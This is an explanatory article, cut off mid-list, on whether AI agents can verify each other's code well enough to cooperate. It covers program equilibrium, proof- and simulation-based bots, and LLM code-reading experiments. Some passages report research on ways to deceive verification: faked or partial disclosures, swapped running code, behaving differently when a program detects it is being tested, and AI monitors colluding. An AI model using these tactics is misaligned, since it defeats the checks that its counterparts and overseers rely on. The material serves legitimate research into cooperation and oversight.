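# Can AI agents verify each other's internal workings well enough to cooperate, and what can they do when they cannot?

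## What would one agent have to verify about another, and why would it help?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model (LLM), that acts for a person or an organisation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the examples of a finance agent that holds the keys to someone's bank account and a procurement agent that negotiates supply contracts. Such agents also have to deal with other agents, whose owners want different things. If one agent could see how another makes its decisions, it could make its cooperation depend on what it saw, and the two might reach agreements that neither would risk on trust alone. Open-source game theory is the study of players who can read each other's decision procedures. Most of that theory assumes that players can do this, but it is the hard part for real AI systems.

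Agents would still need to check each other even if they were all built to be generous. Sellers, buyers and employers want agents that protect their interests, and as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, a negotiating agent should not compromise when a better deal is available. Cooperation between such agents has to benefit both sides.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a version in which two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Suppose that opening the disk lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other programmer's by 3. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first in each cell.

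| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so player 1 does not need to guess what player 2 will do. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

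Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. It is the only Nash equilibrium in this game because a cooperating player always gains by defecting, moving from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from −1 to 0 if the other defects. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that one of the best-known applications of the model is the arms race, in which both sides would prefer mutual disarmament but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons.

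This is a one-shot game, meaning it is played only once. When players expect to meet again, the threat of later retaliation can support cooperation. Without that threat, any cooperation must come from something else, such as what the players can see of each other beforehand.

### Conditional commitment

An unenforced promise does not help, because it leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged, and a player who has promised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting. A promise that binds a player to cooperate whatever the other does is worse, because the other can then defect and collect 3, leaving the promiser with −1.

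A binding conditional promise helps, such as "I will cooperate if you do, and otherwise I will defect." Suppose player 1 can bind itself to that rule and player 2 can see that it has. Player 2 then gets 2 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, and can no longer get 3 by defecting while player 1 cooperates.

Commitments of this kind are common in business. The game theory paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two examples. In a legal contract, each side's commitment to honour the terms depends on the other's. In a price-matching clause, a seller promises to match any competitor's lower price, which removes a rival's reason to undercut and so lets all the sellers charge the monopoly price. Such cooperation benefits the players but may harm everyone else. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study the game for this reason in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source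 Game Theory*. In their application, the players are AI systems that are supposed to check one another on behalf of humans, and mutual cooperation means collusion.

Courts can enforce contracts, but two software agents may have no court to enforce their promises. The conditional promise also creates a logical difficulty when both agents make it. If each will cooperate only if the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises, so the promises alone don't determine which will happen.

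### Program games and the copy-matching program

Tennenholtz gave the conditional promise an exact meaning by turning it into a program. In a program game, each player writes a program and submits it to a shared computer. Each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. This relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or other programs can read and compare. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with developing the formal version.

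Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is one line long:

*If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

When both players submit this copy-matching program, the comparison succeeds on both sides, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.

The pair is stable in the same sense as a Nash equilibrium, except that the players choose programs. Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′. Suppose both players submit the copy-matcher, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2. If player 1 submits any other program instead, its text differs from the copy-matcher's, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 0. Player 1 therefore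 does not gain by switching, and the same argument applies to player 2.

Mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, because if player 2 submits a program that always defects, player 1 can do no better than 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize remains an equilibrium when they choose programs instead. Being able to read each other makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it.

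The copy-matcher is also brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of a comment, a note in the code for human readers which the computer ignores. If a comment is added to player 1's copy, the two programs still contain the same instructions, but their texts differ, so both defect and both players get 0. Versions of the program written in different languages, such as C++ and Python, would also defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report an earlier judgement that the test is too fragile for practical use. That judgement seems right, because agents that work for different owners will have different instructions and often different developers, so a test for exact identity would reject nearly every counterpart worth dealing with.

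The copy-matcher is both simple and brittle because it accepts only exact copies of itself. It never has to predict what the other program will do, since a program with the same text follows the same rule. An agent that accepts counterparts different from itself does have to predict their behaviour. Some programs do this by searching for a mathematical proof about the counterpart or by simulating it. Both approaches assume that the agent has access to the counterpart's real program.

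### The practical question

Clifton's January 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk is about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between very capable AI systems. Clifton observes that some proposed methods for training agents to cooperate assume that each agent can efficiently verify the relevant parts of the other's internal workings. One method, for example, gives each learner access to the numerical parameters of the other's policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions. Clifton asks how agents could carry out such verification in practice, and how they could keep some of the benefits of transparency when they can verify only part of each other's workings. The agenda doesn't answer either question, but Clifton expects that successful real-world audits will probably combine techniques that need different degrees of transparency, since total transparency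 is hard to achieve.

Six years later, Duclaux and colleagues still call full transparency a strong assumption. They write that in most settings of practical interest, players have only partial access to each other. An agent may be able to send questions to a deployed model but not see its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Or it may know little more than that both come from the same company or model family.

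### Five claims inside "I have seen your code"

Part of the difficulty is that verification is several jobs. An agent that says it has seen its counterpart's code, and cooperates on the strength of it, is relying on five separate claims:

1. The disclosed program is genuine and complete.
2. It is the program that is running now.
3. It will behave as claimed on the inputs that matter.
4. Its output determines what the counterpart actually does.
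5. Nobody will replace it or override it later.

In a program game, the rules guarantee nearly all of this. The shared computer shows each program the text that the other player submitted, then runs that text. The game ends once the programs have chosen, so nobody can swap them later. The players only have to predict how the other program will behave, and the copy-matcher avoids this by requiring the other program's text to be identical to its own. Two agents that meet over the internet, each running on its own owner's machines, have none of these guarantees.

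An agent would first have to verify that the other agent's disclosure is genuine and complete. The other agent could write a cooperative-looking program just to show others. It could also send its real program but leave out a component, such as a routine that takes over when a deal exceeds a certain sum. The omission is harder to catch than the forgery because everything the inspecting agent reads is genuine.

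The code disclosed to an agent may be genuine but not the code its counterpart is running. The counterpart's developers may have written the disclosed code and may use it every day, but run a different version for this negotiation. Reading the code more carefully cannot show which version is running, so the evidence has to come from the machine or from the computation itself. Even proof that the disclosed program ran does not rule out another program running beside it.

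Even if the right program is running, the inspecting agent still needs to know what it will do. Reading is enough for a one-line program but not for a neural network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast code, which others can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify, with a policy encoded in neural activations, which they describe as an opaque black box. The agent could instead test its counterpart on sample inputs, but Duclaux and colleagues show that if an observer sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can change its behaviour on every other input without the observer noticing. Tests therefore discourage cheating only when the program cannot tell a test from the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise that someone is testing them.

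Clifton's own example concerns the step from output to action. Two robots play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by simultaneously pressing buttons. Each has read the other's source code. Both programs are copy-matchers, so both output "cooperate". But nobody has verified that the output causes the robot to press the matching button. If the owner of one robot has wired its arm to press "defect" regardless, that owner gets 3 and the other gets −1, even though the code each robot read was accurate. Clifton uses the term "credibility gap" for the difference between what a verified program outputs and what its owner then does. Tennenholtz had already noted that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions, but he assumes, as is standard in such models, that the actions follow. Clifton suggests a possible remedy in research on physical zero-knowledge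 proofs, which aim to establish a fact about a physical object while revealing nothing else about it.

The last claim to verify is that what an inspection finds will stay true for as long as the agreement lasts. An inspection describes a program on the day it is done, and most agreements worth having run for longer than that. Clifton lists the ability of AI systems to modify themselves or build successors among the features that could change how machines interact. An agent's owner can also update it or overrule its decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments show a mild version of the problem. In them, language models write programs to play against each other over several rounds. Before writing its next program, each model can study the code its opponent used in the previous round, but the opponent may have rewritten that code by the time the new program runs.

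An agent can cheat if any one of these five claims fails, and good evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a processor's signed statement about which program it is running doesn't show what the program will do. Fully understanding a set of weights is no use if the other agent has loaded different ones.

Moderate doubts about each of the five claims can together make cooperation not worthwhile, as the payoffs above show. If *p* is the probability that all five claims hold, and the counterpart defects if any of them fails, an agent that cooperates expects 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. If the alternative is mutual defection, worth 0, cooperating is worthwhile only when *p* is above one third. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of each claim falls just short of this if the claims are independent, because *p* is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. If the loss from being cheated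 rises from 1 to 10, *p* must be above five sixths, which means being more than 96 per cent sure of each claim. These numbers are only an illustration, since real doubts will seldom be independent.

### What there is to check in a present-day agent

In the theory, "the program" is a single text, but an agent built on a language model has several parts. These include the model with its weights, a prompt (written instructions that specify whom the model works for and what it should aim at), and tools, such as a browser or a payment system, through which it acts. Many agents also have a memory that carries over from earlier sessions. Ordinary code connects these parts. It controls what the model sees, passes the model's output to the tools, and can block or alter that output on the way.

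An agent would therefore have to verify more than another agent's weights, because the same weights can serve opposite purposes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used one model, Kimi-K2, in all their repeated games and varied its instructions. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive wrote programs that used feints, and they also made the most attempts at exploitation. A counterpart that had verified all of Kimi-K2's weights would not have known which of these agents it was facing.

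The other parts matter for different claims on the list. The prompt can reverse the agent's behaviour, so a disclosure that omits it is incomplete. Memory changes with use, so an agent can pass an inspection in the morning and act on something new by the afternoon, with no change to its weights or code. A credibility gap would arise in the tools and the code around the model, since they determine how the model's output affects the money or the disk space. Many agents run on a model that another company hosts, so the agent's owner may never have held the weights and could not disclose them to a counterpart even if both sides wanted it.

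## How can two programs cooperate by reading each other?

Under full transparency, each program receives the exact text that its counterpart runs. A program can then do better than the copy-matcher by predicting what its counterpart will do and cooperating with any program that will cooperate in return. It can make this prediction through a mathematical proof or by running the counterpart's code.

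### A program that demands proof

The best-known proof-based program goes back to work by Bárász and colleagues in 2014, and Critch calls it FairBot. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Duclaux and colleagues turn into DupocBot. Its rule is:

*Search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with this one. If the search finds one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

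A proof here is a text in a formal language such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs once each program has a number that encodes its text. A program can check mechanically whether a text is a valid proof, so the simplest version of DupocBot goes through every text up to its limit of k characters, in alphabetical order, and checks each one. The rule does not depend on which programming language the counterpart is written in.

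DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as k is large enough to hold the proof. It defects against a program that always defects, because the statement it tries to prove is false. Critch and colleagues note that a budget of 10 characters is too small to prove anything useful about even a one-line program, whereas a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty.

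Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its counterpart cooperates, so its owner never gets −1. This holds for every counterpart and every budget, since a budget that is too small only makes DupocBot defect more often.

A pair of cooperating DupocBots is also a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player who switched to another program could get more only if that program defected while DupocBot cooperated, which soundness rules out.

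### Why two DupocBots cooperate

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though this is much less obvious. Each one cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, so a proof would seem to have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. No finite text could contain all that, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty members, and around 95 per cent of them gave this incorrect answer after a few minutes' discussion.

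The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For any sentence p, if the axioms prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", then they also prove p.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only for sentences p that it can also prove. This is surprising because the statement seems like it should be provable for any sentence. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If we could prove from the axioms that the conjecture is true if it has a proof, then we could prove the conjecture itself, even if it were false.

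For most sentences, then, the condition in Löb's theorem is hard to meet. DupocBot meets it because its own code makes the sentence true whenever a proof exists. Leaving the budget aside for a moment, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let p be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".
2. Suppose that p has a proof. Each copy of DupocBot searches for exactly this proof, so each copy finds it and cooperates. Then p is true.
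3. Step 2 relies only on the text of the program, so the axioms can prove it. They prove "if p has a proof, then p is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove p.
5. Both searches find a proof of p, and both programs cooperate.

Step 4 avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, Ψ, is "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so it is also provable that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That statement is Ψ, so this reasoning proves Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

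The prediction of cooperation is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues compare it to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who understands this and reasons well enough about their own beliefs comes to believe in the cure, and it works.

### What the bounded version adds

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof. The programs that Bárász and colleagues analysed also search without limit, which no physical computer can do. If a program can only search for proofs of up to k characters, the original theorem is not enough, because the proof in step 4 might be longer than that and both searches would then fail.

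Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be the sentence "two DupocBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove, for all k above some number, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch shows that a single proof then establishes p(k) for every k above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular k only requires writing k into it, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. Raising the budget from a thousand to a million multiplies the available space by a thousand but adds only three digits to k. The proof therefore fits within the budget once k is large enough.

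Critch also shows that the two programs don't have to be alike. Roughly speaking, two programs with large enough budgets cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, even if they have different authors and different budgets. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its counterpart's. This program cooperates with DupocBot, even though their texts and tests differ. Programs that choose at random can also cooperate. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 for q = 0.95.

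This removes the copy-matcher's main flaw, but a counterpart still has to be easy to analyse. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complicated for a proof of this in at most k characters, DupocBot defects against it.

The search is also extremely slow. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so searching them alphabetically is hopeless for proofs of realistic size. Critch and colleagues point out that the order doesn't matter. If both programs start with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But this only helps if the programmers know in advance what kind of counterpart their program will meet. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed building a working pair on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected it to be possible. Duclaux and colleagues still describe the full search as impractical, and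 they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

A small change to the rule can have counterintuitive results. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its counterpart will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It seems friendlier, and if the proof system is sound, it defects only against programs that defect, so it never exploits anyone.

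Yet two CupodBots with large proof-search budgets defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists, and they find it. With tiny budgets, they find no proof and cooperate. Because CupodBots cooperate with each other only when they fail to understand each other, Critch and colleagues conclude that organisations should replace CupodBot-like policies with DupocBot-like ones before opening their inner workings to one another.

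Critch and colleagues conjectured but could not prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and −1 respectively. The two programs look like mirror images, with the actions swapped. If the symmetry were perfect, they would have to take opposite actions, and DupocBot would have to defect because no program can exploit it. But both programs use the same proof checker, and swapping their actions does not change the checker. If the proof system encodes cooperation and defection differently, a statement about one might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

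Duclaux and colleagues solve this with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that one action is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The mirror-image argument is therefore valid, so the conjectured outcome holds at every budget. They prove this for their proof system, and a system without this symmetry would need a different argument.

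### Simulating the counterpart

A program can also use simulation, which requires no proofs. It runs its counterpart's code, observes the choice and responds to it. But if both programs do this, neither finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe the solution that Oesterheld published in 2019. His program, which can be called the grounded FairBot, follows this rule, where ε is a small probability:

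*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.*

When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping without starting another. The chain therefore eventually ends, after an average of 1/ε runs, counting the original program. The last program cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so both players get 2.

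A grounded FairBot loses a little against a program that always defects. It cooperates with probability ε and otherwise detects the defection and copies it, so on average its owner loses ε and the defector's owner earns 3ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer when two grounded FairBots meet.

| ε | Always-defector earns | Grounded FairBot earns against it | Average runs when two grounded FairBots meet |
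|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 100 |

To see when cooperation is the best reply, suppose that the counterpart cooperates with probability q. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In Tennenholtz's disk-space game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so the counterpart's owner expects

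−q + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, the owner's payoff rises with q, so the owner does best by always cooperating, which yields 2. At exactly 2/3, the owner gets 2 whatever q is, and above 2/3, defecting yields more. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium whenever ε is at most 2/3.

The calculation assumes that the counterpart cooperates as often in a simulation as in the real game. This is true in a program game, because a program receives the same kind of input in both cases and so cannot detect the simulation. An agent that could recognise a simulation would cooperate there and defect in the real game.

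Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation to proofs because a simulating program is easy to write and treats any two counterparts that act alike in the same way. It also works on counterparts too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks, since it only has to run them. But the proof-based DupocBot has the stronger guarantee, because its owner never loses anything to a defector.

### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

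Transparent programs can sustain other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz described the full range by proving what game theorists call a folk theorem. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and every player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible.

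In the disk-space game the minimax payoff is 0, since a player can always defect. In one equilibrium, therefore, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, so player 1 averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. Player 1 accepts this because player 2's program would defect if player 1 did anything else, and 0.5 is better than 0.

Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing texts, so its equilibria are as brittle as the copy-matcher. Cooper and colleagues ask whether simulation can sustain the same range of outcomes. Oesterheld's original method falls well short, especially with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more. When ε is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they stop. With ε = 0.1, the chance the process ever ends is at most 1 in 9.

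Cooper and colleagues fix this by setting the depth in advance. Each program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 until it reaches one below ε, and the number of entries before that point is the number of levels of simulation it may use. When it simulates the other programs, it gives them the list with one or more entries removed from the front, so they have fewer levels left. The simulations resemble a repeated game in which each program sees what everyone did in the earlier simulated rounds and can punish whoever defected first. Many simulations are duplicates, so storing their results keeps the average running time manageable.

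Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs read the same random list, simulation can sustain all payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, including some that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. This covers essentially all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Without a shared list, simulation cannot always achieve cooperation that should be possible. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if at least two do, everyone gets 9. The other two can therefore limit a defector to 9 by hiring lawyers, so by Tennenholtz's theorem full cooperation should be possible.

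Suppose, however, that the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number so far down its list that every simulation of it within a single run makes the same choice. Each of the other two pirates' programs then detects a defection with probability at most 3/4. Because each program has its own random list, whether one detects a defection is independent of whether the other does and of whether the first pirate actually defects. Punishment with lawyers requires both pirates to hire them, which happens only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate averages 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues extend the negative result to simulation-based programs in general, provided that the programs do not punish by never halting.

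Cooper and colleagues recover the folk theorem without shared randomness for games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the disk-space game. Their result again covers payoffs strictly above the minimax. For games in general, nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### Checking the results by machine

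Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, even for specialists. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its counterpart's defection, and they state that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a high enough limit on its proof search, it instead defects against every program. A proof that it defects would also prove that implication, because "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true of a program that doesn't cooperate. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists.

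To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. The largest part, some 96,000 lines, proves that the proof system can verify its own proofs using limited resources. Critch's bounded theorem requires this, and earlier work had assumed it. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks all the proofs, so their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them. People still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions capture the intended ideas.

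With the outcomes settled, Duclaux and colleagues could study which programs players would choose. They took a library of eight programs, among them DupocBot, CupodBot, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four decide by simulating the counterpart against simple test programs. If players may also choose among the programs at random, the equilibria fall into three separate families:

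- In one family everyone cooperates, and each player gets 2.
- Another consists of a single equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18, and each expects 1.5.
- In the remaining family everyone defects and gets 0.

DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. In one of these equilibria, each player chooses the unconditional cooperator two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third of the time. A player who switches to constant defection gets 3 from the unconditional cooperator and 0 from DupocBot, an average of 2, which is no more than they get by cooperating. If the other player used DupocBot any less, the defector would get a higher average than by cooperating.

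Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 of their random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, 97.5 per cent did. These results are encouraging for populations that have time to adapt, but they depend on which programs are in the library, and they don't show what two agents would do if they met only once.

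### Outcomes that depend on an open question

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with itself. The other nine outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

It is difficult to prove that a program will cooperate when its cooperation depends on its own search failing. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that the program will cooperate, which requires a proof of at most k characters that the program's search through all proofs of at most k characters finds nothing.

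Proving that a false sentence has no short proof is nearly the same as proving that the axioms lead to no short contradiction, because anything can be proved from a contradiction in a few more lines. For any given n, it can be proved from the axioms that they lead to no contradiction of up to n characters, since this is a finite check. But nobody knows whether a proof of about n characters is enough. If it isn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3 while the other program gets −1. Showing that DupocBot finds its proof and cooperates would therefore settle the question.

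The same uncertainty affects PrudentBot, a stricter program that cooperates only if it proves that its counterpart will cooperate with it and will defect against a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit programs that always cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate if the proofs of failure fit within their budgets and otherwise defect.

Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proofs don't fit, then repeat the analysis assuming they do. Only two pairings in the eight-program library change. The fully cooperative equilibria remain, and 95.9 per cent of the simulated populations reach them. Whether the proofs fit therefore matters a lot for particular pairs of programs but little for whether cooperation is possible.

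### What the theory takes for granted

The programs in these results are a few lines long. Researchers chose them because people can reason about them, yet the reasoning still fills a large formal library. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine how an arbitrary program behaves, and Cooper and colleagues expect that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation requires no proofs, but the agent needs a complete, runnable copy of its counterpart, including any private instructions from the counterpart's owner.

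The guarantees also depend on having the exact code. If the counterpart runs a different program from the one DupocBot read, DupocBot's proof doesn't apply, and its owner can end up with −1. Duclaux and colleagues find that DupocBot loses its protection against exploitation when it has only partial information about its counterpart.

Finally, the players have to aim for the same equilibrium. A player could submit a program that cooperates half the time if its counterpart is certain to cooperate, and always defects otherwise. Against a counterpart that is certain to cooperate, this program earns its owner 2.5. If both players submit it, neither program is certain to cooperate, so both defect and both players get 0, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

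## What do language-model agents do when they can read each other's code?

A language model can read code much as a human programmer does and predict what the code will do without a proof or a simulation. Earlier programs were bad at this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every entry received its opponent's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

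To cooperate by exchanging code, an agent must be able to predict what a given program will do and to write a program that others can safely trust. There is good evidence that language models can predict what short programs will do if the programs weren't written to mislead, but much weaker evidence that they can write trustworthy ones.

### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a test called SPARC from 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and the longest has 278. A language model reads one program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer.

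They also checked whether the models relied on comments and names. In one version of the test, they deleted the comments and gave the classes (the named units of code that define each strategy) meaningless names. In another, they scrambled nearly every name in the program. The table shows how often four of the models were right when they reasoned before answering.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
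|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The models evidently followed the logic of the code, since they did almost as well without the names. Reasoning mattered more than the names did. When Mistral Small had to answer without reasoning first, it was right only 40.2 per cent of the time on the original code, which is worse than guessing. All the models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

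The best score still means about one wrong answer in eight. If an agent's predictions of cooperation were right 88 per cent of the time, it would just exceed the five-sixths threshold for the disk-space game with a loss of 10. That calculation doesn't allow for any doubt about whether the program is genuine or is the one running.

SPARC is also easier than a real encounter. The other player always cooperates, so the models never have to predict a program that is reading their own. The programs come from a public library, which the models may have seen in training, and the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise what the programs do.

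### Playing with readable programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025, write programs for two games. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with ten stages per run. At every stage, both agents submitted a new program to play the game.

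The model could study its opponent's previous program between stages. During play, the model's own program received the opponent's current code as text. It could search that text for patterns, but it couldn't call the model to interpret the text.

Programs searched their opponent's current code most at the first stage and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of later strategies as having no clear link to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

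This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium, which depends on each program reacting to the program it is facing now. These agents mostly reacted to past code and past moves, and repetition alone can sustain that kind of cooperation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which language models played the ordinary repeated game against 240 classical strategies, without exchanging code. The models did about as well as the best-known strategies, playing generously and retaliating when provoked. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran no version of their games without code, so their results don't show how much reading the code added. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other still failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

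Agents of all kinds generally earned most against fair players, the agents told to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Although opponents could read their code, the fair players lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the deceivers and the plain score-maximisers, and the deceivers did not substantially outperform their opponents. In simulated populations where the more successful kinds of agent spread, score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of fair players was stable, but so was a population of deceivers.

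A smaller experiment came closer to the theory and improved on the copy-matcher. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare the opponent's code with their own and cooperate if the two are similar enough. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten matches, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

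It is less clear that the comparison caused the cooperation. The instructions encouraged the model to cooperate at first and to fall back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the code analysis was inconclusive. They also suggested counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code, and perhaps cooperating with very short programs. An opponent's code could be worded to pass such tests, but the programs only played each other, so none faced an opponent designed to do this.

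### Writing a program in reply to another

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, have the language model do all the reading. Their method uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works as follows:

1. Each of two agents starts with a simple program.
2. One program stays fixed. The other agent's model receives its source code and writes a program in reply.
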